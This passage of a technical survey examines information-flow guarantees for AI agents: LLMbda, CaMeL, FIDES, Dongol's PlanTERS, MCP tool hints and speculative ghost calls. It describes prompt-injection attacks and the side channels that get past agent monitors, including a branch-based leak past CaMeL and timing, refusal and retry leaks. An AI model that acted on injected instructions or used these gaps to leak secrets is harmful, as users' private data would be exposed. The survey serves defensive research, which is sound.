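Van der Meyden argues that Haigh and Young's definition allows some information flows that it should forbid, and proposes a stricter one based on the most that each party could have learned from the actions of others. This definition still accepts a system in which the intermediary forwards an email attachment without opening it, so van der Meyden also offers definitions based on what the intermediary has actually observed. The difference matters to a company that relies on human approval, because a reviewer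 who approves an agent's message without reading the attachment has not checked everything the agent is sending.

### Allowing some disclosure

A common objection is that noninterference forbids disclosures people want. A login page has to reveal whether a password is correct, which depends on the secret password. Purdue University gives encrypted messages as another example, since the encrypted text depends on the original even if nobody else can read it.

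The usual reply is declassification, which means specifying what information about a secret the system may release. Let R(x) be the permitted information about x. The variation version then becomes

f(x, z) = f(y, z), whenever R(x) = R(y).

Suppose get_customer is allowed to send the mapping service a customer's postcode but not the full address. We compare only customers who share a postcode, and the messages to the mapping service must be the same for all of them. If the tool also sent the street name, the messages would differ for two customers with the same postcode but different streets, which would violate this rule.

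Declassification makes noninterference usable, but the guarantee then depends on how well R is chosen. Purdue University notes that writing these policies takes programmers a lot of work, and that users often need to make the decisions themselves. Small disclosures can also add up. If a system releases only whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is correct, an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually learn the PIN. Goguen and Meseguer's original paper already included a conditional form of noninterference, which lets a policy permit a disclosure after an authorised user has approved it.

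### Noninterference for language-model agents

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a noninterference theorem for agents written in LLMbda, a small programming language based on the lambda calculus. An LLMbda program can send prompts to a language model, start a separate conversation, clear the current one, and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label recording whether it is secret, untrusted, both or neither. A result that depends on a secret is also labelled secret, even if the program used the secret only to decide what to do next.

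Tracking such decisions is difficult. Garby and colleagues found a mistake in CaMeL, an earlier defence that runs model-written code under a similar labelling system. Here is an example of the kind of program that exposes it:

```
rich := true;  tmp := true
if balance > 10000 then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send an email to the attacker
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. If the balance is 20,000, `tmp` becomes false and is marked as secret. The program then skips the third line, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret, and the email goes out. If the balance is 5,000, the program sets `rich` to false and sends nothing. The attacker can tell which side of 10,000 the balance is on. CaMeL tracks only the branch taken in each run, but the leak comes from the difference between the two runs.

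A program in LLMbda can't change ordinary variables, but it can add to its conversation with the model, which raises the same problem. LLMbda therefore stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation in a branch that depends on a secret. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds a message only if a secret value is true. LLMbda stops the run when the value is true, but would let it finish if the value were false.

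An observer who notices whether the program finishes can therefore learn something about the secret. This makes the theorem *termination-insensitive*, meaning that it allows secrets to affect whether a run finishes but not to affect the public results in any other way. Most security guarantees of this kind make the same exception.

The theorem is also probabilistic, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Two runs with the same secret may produce different results by chance, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the results that an observer can see. Suppose an agent publicly approves or refuses a request:

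| Public result | Probability with secret A | Probability with secret B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None, because the run does not finish | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

The theorem guarantees that the larger probabilities for the visible results add up to at most 1. Here they add up to exactly 1, so the difference is allowed. If all the unfinished runs with secret A had ended in refusal, and all those with secret B in approval, both secrets would have given a 50% chance of each result. If every run finished and the agent approved 90% of requests with secret A but 10% with secret B, the larger probabilities would add up to 1.8, which the theorem rules out.

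Garby and colleagues first compared only the runs that finish, but this turned out to be the wrong definition. In the table, 63% of finished runs end in approval with secret A and 44% with secret B, although the whole difference could come from which runs finish. Their final definition also limits how much an observer can learn from the results. If you take the absolute difference between the two secrets in the probability of each visible result, half the sum of these differences can be no more than the average chance that a run doesn't finish. Both numbers are 0.15 in the example. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical for both secrets.

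The exception for termination can be dangerous if software that the guarantee doesn't cover restarts failed runs. CaMeL's retry loop is outside its tracking system, so an attacker could learn one bit of a secret from whether each attempt fails, and eventually recover all of it. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program that the theorem covers.

Garby and colleagues proved their theorems in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and the same Lean code runs the agents. The proofs cover every program in the language, including programs the model writes while the agent is running. But they treat tools and data sources as part of the program. If a real get_customer tool also sends addresses to a mapping service but its LLMbda version leaves this out, the theorem doesn't rule out the leak.

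LLMbda also has a command called "endorse", which relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot cause secrets to leak, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The theorem doesn't show that the endorsed data are trustworthy. In tests on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

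The tests give only limited evidence about the labels themselves. The agent made its plan before reading any untrusted data, and in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. When not under attack, the agent completed 65% to 75% of its tasks, depending on the model, compared with 38% for CaMeL with its policy checks on. Some of this advantage came from endorsement, without which the two models tested completed 54% and 63%.

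### A weaker guarantee that permits more

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses labels in a similar way but provides a weaker guarantee. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) argues that full noninterference would be too restrictive for agents. In practice, once an agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call any tool that might change something public.

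FIDES instead guarantees *explicit secrecy*: if the calls an agent made in one run are applied to another database that differs only in its secrets, the public data must end up the same. This stops the agent from copying a secret into a public record, but it doesn't cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of calls. For example, an agent might read a customer's confidential balance and call a refund tool only if the balance is above 10,000. An observer who sees the refund call learns that the balance is above 10,000, even if the call contains no secret data.

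Explicit secrecy therefore resembles the definition of a side-effect-free call in that both hold the later calls fixed. LLMbda's theorem covers the agent's decisions as well. The proof for FIDES also assumes that the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and does not cover timing or the sizes of network messages.

FIDES policies can also accept some untrusted data if its type limits how much information it can carry. For example, an isolated model might read an untrusted email and return only yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, though several answers together can carry more. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell whether such an answer is an intended exception or a real leak.

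The weaker guarantee still stops many practical attacks. Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES blocked every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With the same kind of policy enforcement, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's o1, and 8% more with GPT-4o. One reason is that FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable and pass it to another tool without showing it to the main model. The agent can then forward an email without reading any instructions an attacker has hidden in it.

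## Observers of different strength: messages, timing, refusals and hardware traces

The guarantees for LLMbda and FIDES don't cover everything an observer might notice. LLMbda's theorem allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, and the proof for FIDES does not cover timing. How much these exceptions matter depends on what the observer can see. In several lines of research, anyone stating a guarantee therefore has to specify the observer, and the same program can meet the guarantee for one observer but not for another.

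### Leaks through silence

In its usual form, termination-insensitive noninterference requires two runs that differ only in their secrets to end with the same public data, but only if both finish. It therefore accepts this program:

```
if secret = 0 then loop forever
public := 0
```

An observer who can tell that the program has stalled learns whether the secret is 0. Researchers often defended the exception by arguing that a run can leak at most one bit this way.

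Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this defence fails when a program can produce output as it runs. Here is their example in simplified notation:

```
for i = 0 to max
   output i
   if i = secret then loop forever
```

If the secret is 3, the output is 0, 1, 2, 3 and then nothing. An observer who recognises the stall learns the whole secret, while one who can't tell a stalled program from a slow one learns only that the secret is at least 3. Established tools for checking information flow, including Jif and FlowCaml, accept this program because the outer loop does not depend on the secret and the branch that does depend on it produces no output.

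For programs with output, Askarov and colleagues define termination-insensitive noninterference by what an observer knows after each output. The observer may learn something from the fact that another output appears, but nothing from its value. In a deterministic program with fixed public inputs, the outputs for any two secrets must therefore match until one run stops producing output. The counting program meets this condition but fails the termination-sensitive version, which also forbids learning from whether another output appears.

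Askarov and colleagues also prove that no program meeting the weaker condition can leak a secret much faster than by counting. An observer who waits for at most t outputs can see only t + 1 outcomes, because the program either stalls before one of those outputs or produces them all. Identifying every possible N-bit secret with certainty therefore takes at least 2^N − 1 outputs. If all secrets are equally likely, watching t outputs raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/2^N to at most (t + 1)/2^N.

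In their experiment, a version of the counting program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. At that rate, leaking a credit card number would take about eighteen and a half days, and leaking a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible. The exception is therefore much more dangerous for a PIN or a customer number than for a key.

The observer in the experiment was a second program that checked at intervals whether the output had changed. If it hadn't, the observer concluded that the first program had stalled. An observer can't wait forever, so in practice it needs a clock to detect a stall, and it can use the clock to learn other things too.

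### Adding a clock

Timing-sensitive noninterference assumes the observer sees when each output occurs, so two runs that differ only in their secrets must produce the same outputs at the same times.

Suppose get_customer takes 50 milliseconds to fetch a record from the database and 2 to fetch it from its private cache. A colleague who can't time the call gets the same record either way, so they can't detect an earlier lookup by the agent. A colleague who can time it, and who gets customer 7's record in 2 milliseconds, can tell that someone looked up that customer recently.

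The service could hide the cache by making every reply take 50 milliseconds, but the cache would then no longer speed up replies for callers. Barthe, Rezk and Warnier describe how to remove timing leaks automatically by rewriting programs that already satisfy termination-insensitive noninterference. An earlier method by Agat rewrites programs by adding dummy assignments and branches.

### Observers who see only a property of the output

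Other observers see less than the full output. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2004), in *Abstract Non-Interference*, generalised noninterference to observers who see only some property of a result, such as whether a number is positive. Let φ(x) be the part of the input x that we hold fixed, and let ρ be the observer's view of the output. In simplified form, a program P satisfies abstract noninterference when

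if φ(x) = φ(y), then ρ(P(x)) = ρ(P(y)), for all inputs x and y.

Ordinary noninterference is the case where φ(x) is the public input and ρ shows the whole public output.

Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2009), in *A proof system for Abstract Non-Interference*, illustrate the idea with a loop like this one, where n is secret and x is public:

```
while n > 0
   x := x + 2
   n := n − 1
```

Suppose x starts at 5. The table compares this loop with one that adds 1 each time.

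| Secret n | Final x, adding 2 | Parity | Final x, adding 1 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | odd | 8 | even |
| 4 | 13 | odd | 9 | odd |

An observer who sees the final value of x can work out n in both versions. An observer who sees only whether x is odd or even learns nothing from the first version, but learns from the second whether n is odd or even.

For the parity observer, the first loop is also equivalent to doing nothing, because it never changes the parity of x. But the loop is not side-effect-free for this observer if a later call can halve x. Starting from x = 4 and n = 1, halving gives 2 without the loop and 3 with it.

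Giacobazzi and Mastroeni also show that one can calculate from a program the most discerning observer who still learns nothing from it. In the loop that adds 2, a starting value x can end as x or x + 2, depending on n. An observer who learns nothing therefore cannot tell x from x + 2 for any x, and so can distinguish at most odd from even.

### Traces left in a processor

Speculative execution in processors is the best-known case of an observer seeing more than a security guarantee covers. When a program reaches a branch and the data that determines its direction isn't ready, the processor predicts the direction and starts executing the instructions there. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the registers and main memory, so at the level of instructions it is as if the extra work never happened. But its caches, which hold recently used data, still reflect what it read during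 that work. Spectre attacks use these traces to recover data that the program would not have read in an ordinary run. Speculative tool calls have a similar problem, since outside services keep the requests after an agent abandons them.

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, define security against such leaks by comparing two ways of running the same program. Their observer sees the address of every memory access and the target of every jump. Let N(s) be what this observer sees when the program starts in state s and runs without speculation, and S(s) what the observer sees with speculation. The program satisfies speculative noninterference when, for any states s and t with the same public data,

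if N(s) = N(t), then S(s) = S(t).

The ordinary run is the reference point. A program that leaks a secret even without speculation can satisfy this definition, because the definition asks only whether speculation adds a leak. The standard example that fails is the following program:

```
if y < size then
   v := A[y]
   read B[v]
```

If y is too large, the ordinary run reads nothing from either list. A speculating processor may read past the end of A and then read an address in B that depends on what it found. Two states that differ only in the data beyond the end of A therefore look the same in ordinary runs but different in speculative ones.

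Manufacturers do not publish how their processors predict branches, so Guarnieri and colleagues assume a predictor that is always wrong. They prove that a program that passes with this predictor passes with any other, as long as the processor runs ahead by no more than a set number of instructions. They tested their tool on 240 compiled versions of 15 known vulnerable programs. It found all the known leaks, some new ones, and places where compilers had added unnecessary protection.

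### Contracts between hardware and software

A programmer who wants to prevent such leaks has to know what the processor may reveal. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, propose writing this down as a contract, which assigns each run of a program a trace of what an attacker might learn from it. The contract divides the work:

- The processor must ensure that two runs with the same contract trace look the same to an attacker who watches its caches and certain other internal components.
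- The programmer must ensure that secrets do not affect the contract trace.

If the processor and the programmer both meet the contract's requirements, secrets do not affect what the attacker sees. A contract that exposes more information is easier for the processor to satisfy but harder for the programmer.

The table gives verdicts for the program above ("check first") and for a variant that reads A[y] before checking y ("read first"). The verdict for "check first" is whether data outside the list can leak. "Read first" is allowed to use the secret data, and its verdict is whether it leaks them. A barrier is an instruction that stops speculation.

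| What the contract exposes | Check first | Read first | Read first, with a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps and addresses in the ordinary run | secure | secure | secure |
| The same, plus every value loaded | secure | leaks | leaks |
| Jumps and addresses, including after wrong predictions | leaks | leaks | secure |
| Jumps and addresses in the ordinary run, but only jumps after wrong predictions | secure | secure | secure |

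Each column contains both verdicts, secure and leaking, for a single unchanged program. The second and third rows show that the observers are again only partially ordered, because "check first" is secure under the second contract and leaks under the third, while the reverse is true of "read first, with a barrier".

The hardware defences that Guarnieri and colleagues studied protect data that the processor reads only during speculation. With these defences, "check first" needs no barrier. Cryptographic code must read its secrets during normal execution, so its programmers still need barriers or further checks. The proofs use a simplified processor model, and a real chip might not satisfy the contract its designers intended. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) is about checking processor designs against such contracts.

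### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injected instructions

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) applies a similar comparison to AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that choose a plan of tool calls before they read any untrusted content. A trusted monitor then allows or refuses each call.

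The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. An agent has a leak between two secrets if the attacker can supply the same content in two runs, one with each secret, and see different results. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever it has a leak between two secrets, the reference agent starting with the same memory also has a leak between them, even if the attacker has to supply different content to expose it.

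This last allowance decides the case Dongol calls Meeting Reply. A user lets an agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction makes the agent send the calendar to an attacker who hasn't asked for one. The agent is relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent with a genuine request. Noninterference would reject this agent, and declassification would accept it only if someone wrote a rule permitting the release. PlanTERS uses the reference agent's behaviour instead of such a rule.

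In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and an injection makes the agent send it. No email could make the reference agent reveal the code, so relative security fails.

The verdict on Meeting Reply covers only the injection that Dongol models. It also doesn't mean that the agent did what the user wanted, because she had agreed to share her calendar only with people who requested meetings.

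An agent can also be relatively secure even if it leaks a secret faster than an honest run would. Suppose a plan lets anyone guess a four-digit PIN and replies "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the PIN itself. The agent is relatively secure, because an attacker could have distinguished any two PINs in an honest run by guessing one of them. But an honest run only reveals whether one guess is right, while the injected run reveals the PIN. Dongol therefore defines a stricter, *uniform* version, in which the content given to the reference agent may depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secrets. The agent in this example fails the uniform version, because no single guess distinguishes every pair of PINs.

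### Timing and refusals in PlanTERS

Dongol defines three kinds of attacker:

- An *event-level* attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it, such as emails to its own address.
- A *step-level* attacker also sees at which step of the run each call happens.
- An attacker *with views* can also see some refused requests, or which source the agent reads from.

The Call Approval example separates the first two. A user approves the exact text of a reply, which allows the agent to send it once. Before the agent does so, an injection makes the model try to send private data instead. The outcome depends on whether the private data happen to match the approved reply exactly.

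| | Private data differ from the reply | Private data match the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected message | refused | sent |
| Planned reply | sent | refused, because the approval is used up |
| Event-level attacker sees | the reply | the reply |
| Step-level attacker sees | the reply, on schedule | the reply, one step early |

The agent is relatively secure at the event level but insecure at the step level, where the attacker learns whether the private data match the reply. The event-level result holds for every injection aimed at sending messages, provided the model eventually stops following injections. The step-level leak is small because each approved reply tests only one possible value of the private data. If the user instead approves the next message regardless of its content, the injected message can use that approval, and even an event-level attacker receives the private data.

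Refusals can change a verdict too. In Permission Probe, an injection makes the agent call an internal tool that works only if the user has turned on a private setting. An attacker who can't see the tool learns nothing, even with a clock. But if the refusal produces an error message that the attacker can read, the attacker learns whether the setting is on. In another example, the monitor refuses to send any text based on the user's private notes. An attacker who sees only which tool the monitor blocked learns nothing, but one who sees the blocked text may learn what the notes say.

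Security at the step level does not imply security at the event level, even though the step-level attacker sees more, because Dongol's step-level definition compares only runs of the same length. Suppose a secret bit determines whether the agent takes an extra internal step, and an injection sends that bit to the attacker. The runs for the two values of the bit have different lengths, so the step-level definition never compares them and the agent passes. The agent fails the event-level definition, which does compare these runs and so exposes the leak.

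The event-level definition has its own gap, because it compares runs only if the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next. If the monitor allows an injected call for one secret and refuses it for another, a real recipient could tell the secrets apart by counting messages, but the definition does not classify this as a leak. Dongol proves that the two levels give the same result when the timing of calls and reads depends only on the attacker's content.

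### What PlanTERS proves and leaves out

The main general result is the *fence theorem*. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The agent is then relatively secure at the event level, whatever its plan. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor refuses it without any effect the attacker can see, and the reference agent waits. Both then continue with the plan.

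The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call and that whether the model obeys it depends only on how many steps the agent has taken. The basic version covers runs that finish, and a second version covers runs that never finish, provided the model cannot keep obeying injections forever.

Such a fence can block legitimate work. An agent can't answer an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn its sending tool. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that refused every call would pass, so a company would have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

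Withdrawing a tool can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent also reveals the secret. If the company withdraws only the email tool, the reference agent reveals nothing, and the web request becomes a leak. Security results for separate tools also can't be safely combined, since one of Dongol's agents is secure with only its inbox or only its web-fetching tool but leaks with both.

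Dongol gives verdicts for 25 small agents and proves them, along with the general theorems, in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. The examples isolate particular mechanisms rather than model complete products. The framework excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow. It also excludes systems of several agents, injections that cause harm without leaking anything, and models whose compliance depends on a secret or on the monitor's refusals.

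A call in PlanTERS returns only whether the monitor allowed it, so a lookup such as get_customer does not fit the framework directly. Dongol instead treats any data an injection could fetch through a tool as already in the agent's memory. The theorems also rely on assumptions about the software around the agent. One is that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see, which would be false if the reply loaded an image from the attacker's server.

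### Can a stronger observer defeat every guarantee?

These examples support a sceptical argument. Whenever a program passes, someone can describe another observer, with a clock, a view of the cache or a copy of the error messages, for whom it may fail. The person issuing a guarantee can also choose an observer for whom the program passes, however much it reveals to everyone else, and Giacobazzi and Mastroeni's method could help find such an observer.

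The argument is convincing against a guarantee that names no observer, or names one chosen to fit the program. It is weaker when the observer is based on evidence about who will have access to the system and what they can measure. Before Spectre, programmers of cryptographic code commonly assumed an attacker who saw only the jumps and addresses of ordinary runs. Proofs based on that assumption remained valid after Spectre, but they no longer described real processors. Once Guarnieri and colleagues wrote the assumption as a contract, programmers could compare it with alternatives and work out which programs needed barriers.

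A company can also change a system so that real observers see no more than the guarantee assumes. In Call Approval, the attacker has to notice that a reply left one step early. If the mail server released messages only on the hour, the attacker would rarely notice the difference. The hourly schedule would delay every reply, though, and a later change to the mail server could remove the protection even if the agent stayed the same.

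## What HTTP, MCP and agent runtimes promise today

Few tools come with a guarantee as exact as Dongol's. Most come with a label such as "safe", "read-only" or "idempotent", and the software that calls them acts on that label. Some of these labels come from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to send requests to web servers. MCP defines its own labels for agents' tools.

### Safe requests on the web

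Every HTTP request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or DELETE for removing one. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as safe if the client, the program sending the request, "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. GET is safe by this definition, but DELETE is not. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden.

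A server may still change something when it handles a safe request. Most servers log every request, and a GET counts as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and crashes the server. Clicking on an advertisement also sends a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser's account. Fielding calls these requests safe because the client did not ask for the effects and so cannot be held accountable for them. An earlier version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, gives the same reason and adds that nobody can ensure that a GET has no side effects.

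Fielding (2002) wrote on a mailing list that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, not its results. He argued that if someone loses money because of a GET, whoever implemented the server is at fault, not the user or the interface.

The definition therefore concerns responsibility more than visibility. This is practical, because a client has to choose a method before it knows what the server will do. In a discussion among HTTP's maintainers, Rose (2017) read the standard as leaving the judgement to the client alone.

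The closest thing to an observer in this definition is a client that looks only at the resource it asked about. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft of a new method for searches, makes this almost explicit. It calls a query safe "with regard to the resource identified by the request URI" (the address in the request), which leaves open whether the query may change other data.

All five effects of get_customer could accompany a safe GET, provided the client neither asked for them nor expected them to do harm. A safe request can therefore still have side effects that a colleague can see, such as a new last-viewed date. In Salesforce, the client causes that update by adding FOR VIEW to its query, so it has asked for a change and the request isn't safe. If the service updated the date without being asked, the request would be safe, but the colleague would see the same new date.

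In HTTP, whether a method is safe is a separate matter from whether it discloses data. A web form that uses GET puts the user's input in the URL, and Fielding warns that this may expose sensitive data. A POST request can carry the same data in its body, but POST is not a safe method. A developer who wants a search to reveal less may therefore have to give up the "safe" label. The QUERY draft would avoid this choice, because QUERY is a safe method that can carry the search terms in the body.

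Idempotence in HTTP also depends on what the client intended. PUT, which replaces a resource, is idempotent even if the server logs each request separately or keeps every revision. Someone who reads the revision history may therefore see two entries for one intended change. Clients may resend an idempotent request after losing the connection. They should not automatically resend other requests unless they know that repetition is harmless or that the server never applied the original.

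The "safe" label exists so that search engines can crawl the web, and browsers can fetch pages before the user asks for them, without doing damage. This works only if website owners disable actions such as deletion for safe methods, as the standard requires. Some content-editing software deletes a page when anyone opens an address ending in "?do=delete", so a crawler that followed every link could delete the whole site.

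### Four hints in MCP

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the runtime that calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol explains what each hint is for and what a client should assume if it is missing:

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
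| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | no | if yes, skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | Are its changes destructive, and not just additions? | yes | if yes, warn the user |
| idempotentHint | Can the client safely repeat a call with the same arguments? | no | if yes, retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool interact with an open-ended set of outside parties? | yes | if yes, check the output for untrusted content |

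The defaults are worst-case values, so a tool with no hints counts as possibly destructive and in contact with the outside world, even if it only adds two numbers.

The Model Context Protocol's explanation does not define "environment". Its C# documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, also refers to updates to a tool's "environment". The Rust library documentation on Docs.rs, *ToolAnnotations*, uses "state" instead, but doesn't specify whose state or which part of it.

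An honest developer could label get_customer as read-only or not. The tool is read-only if its environment is the customer's name and address, but not if its environment is everything the service stores, because of effects (a) to (d). idempotentHint is ambiguous in the same way, because a second call adds a second line to the log.

The openWorldHint hint comes closest to mentioning an observer, but it doesn't distinguish between outside parties. Model Context Protocol notes that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine. The suggested check on a tool's output also concerns incoming information, so it doesn't address the outgoing information that makes effect (e) a problem.

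A stricter client could use the hint to block open-world tools once the agent has read private data, a policy that Model Context Protocol gives as an example. That rule would still not stop get_customer from sending the first address to the mapping service, because the tool reads and sends the address in a single call. When the client applies the rule, the agent has not yet read anything private.

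Each hint also applies to a whole tool, although a call's effects can depend on its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's revision of 28 July 2026, includes a sample tool, execute_sql, that runs whatever database query the agent supplies. One query might read a customer's record and another might delete it, so a fixed hint has to allow for the worst case. According to Model Context Protocol, a group working on MCP's annotations is considering a draft proposal for checks before a call, as well as hints that can change between calls. The group can only recommend changes.

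Elsewhere, the July specification is more exact about who can see what. A server's list of tools may change over time, but not as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. This is a small noninterference requirement in which the observer is a client requesting the list. The specification also lets servers copy chosen arguments into message headers so that network equipment can route requests. It warns developers not to copy passwords or personal data, because anyone operating that equipment can read the headers. A server that started copying customer numbers into headers would expose them to a new observer without having to change its readOnlyHint.

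The specification also requires servers to limit how often clients call tools. If read-only calls count towards the same limit as other calls, they have an effect like (d), which other users who share the limit will notice.

Another change in July makes some stored data easier to notice. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which had let a server connect one request with the next. A server that stores a shopping basket now gives the agent a basket number to include in later calls. As with Felleisen's transaction counter in a functional language, the interface now shows that something persists between calls, although the basket's contents stay on the server.

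### Why clients should distrust the hints

An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, every annotation became a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it. The official MCP library for TypeScript is closer to Hosmer's position. Under its *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, clients should never base decisions about using tools on hints from untrusted servers.

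Even an honest developer and a careful client may have different environments in mind, so trusting a server solves only part of the problem. Model Context Protocol advises companies that need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. If the company blocked the service's outgoing connections, get_customer could not contact the mapping company, regardless of its hints. The block would not stop the last-viewed date from changing, because that change happens inside the service.

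### How developers use the hints

Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints on 98,291 tools. On 27 July 2026 they took a snapshot of the official MCP registry and asked its 9,234 remote servers for their tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one. They left out another 9,454 servers that had no remote address, because testing those would have meant running their code.

One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one, so the overall figures say more about that publisher than about developers in general:

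| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| destructiveHint set where it has a meaning | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive, where this has a meaning | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Servers set destructiveHint on 65.8% of all tools, but they also marked most of those tools as read-only, which makes destructiveHint meaningless. The most common combination of hints overall describes a tool that changes nothing but may contact outside parties. A client that checks only readOnlyHint would approve every tool with this combination.

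Excluding the largest publisher, 47.2% of the tools had no hints set, which was the most common choice. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any tools in their census or compare the hints with what the tools do. They note that such a comparison would require analysing the tools' code.

Mohammadi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that labels depend on what the labeller counts as a change. They used fixed rules to classify the effects of 394 tool calls, then had a language model classify the same calls. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the calls. They disagreed partly because the model treated a provider's logging as a change of state, while the rules classed the same calls as external reads. The study compared the labels with each other, not with the calls' behaviour, but the same ambiguity affects get_customer.

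Even MCP's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added them to the rest.

Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to Model Context Protocol, no client yet lets users filter tools by their hints. The closest equivalent is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users turn on. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation prompts a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, whereas large companies want more kinds of annotation. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed new annotations for trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in the existing hints.

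To work out what a better interface would have to provide, Trofimov and Novikov also listed eight ways a workflow can go wrong even though its tool calls succeed, and identified what the runtime would need from its tools to prevent each one. The four hints don't fully express any of these requirements. In one case, an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on it. Preventing this requires control over who sees an effect and when, which no hint covers.

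### Deciding which calls to make early

Some runtimes make speculative calls so that the agent spends less time waiting for tools. The runtime has to decide which calls are acceptable to make even if their results go unused, and the usual test is whether a call changes state. For example, PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, from a course on writing MCP tools in Rust, marks a read-only tool with the comment "safe to call speculatively". Speculative Interaction Agents, a system by Hooper and colleagues, makes only read-only calls in advance.

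The test works as its designers intended, since the runtime can abandon a call without undoing anything if the call leaves the task's data unchanged. The test's implied observer is the rest of the agent's task. An outside service that receives the call is a different observer, and it keeps its records whether or not the agent uses the result.

Mohammadi and colleagues use the term *ghost tool call* for a speculative call that an outside observer can detect and that the agent then abandons. They distinguish five kinds of observer:

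| Observer | What it can typically see |
|---|---|
| Provider of the tool | the arguments, the account, and the time and size of each request |
| Network | destinations, timing, sizes and retries, but not encrypted arguments |
| Runtime log | the full trace, including which calls were guesses |
| Co-tenant, meaning another user of the same service | what is in the cache, delays, and how much of a shared limit remains |
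| Auditor | whatever the runtime records |

The mapping company that receives addresses from get_customer is a provider in this scheme. A colleague who shares its request quota is a co-tenant.

### Calls sent and calls needed

To measure what speculation reveals, Mohammadi and colleagues compare two traces. The issued trace S contains every call the runtime sent. The committed trace C contains only those whose results or effects the agent ended up using. For an observer i, the extra exposure is

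Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) \ Oᵢ(C),

which means everything in the observer's view of S that is missing from its view of C. As with the definition of a side-effect-free call, the view of C comes from a separate run, in which the runtime made only the needed calls from the start.

In the example of the user ending a lease early, the agent needed only the search about tenants' rights. Because it also searched for apartments and loan rates, the search provider sees two queries instead of one, and the loan service sees one instead of none. The tenants' rights search was also a guess, but it was correct, so the search provider would have seen that query anyway. Running it early reveals more only to an observer who can tell from the times or order of the calls that it came early.

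Mohammadi and colleagues then state two propositions:

- **Nothing done afterwards can erase a ghost call.** If an observer keeps its own records outside the runtime's control, no rule that applies only after the agent has chosen what to do can remove the call from what the observer has already seen.
- **Read-only does not mean unobservable.** A read-only call can still reveal something through its arguments, its destination, or details such as its timing.

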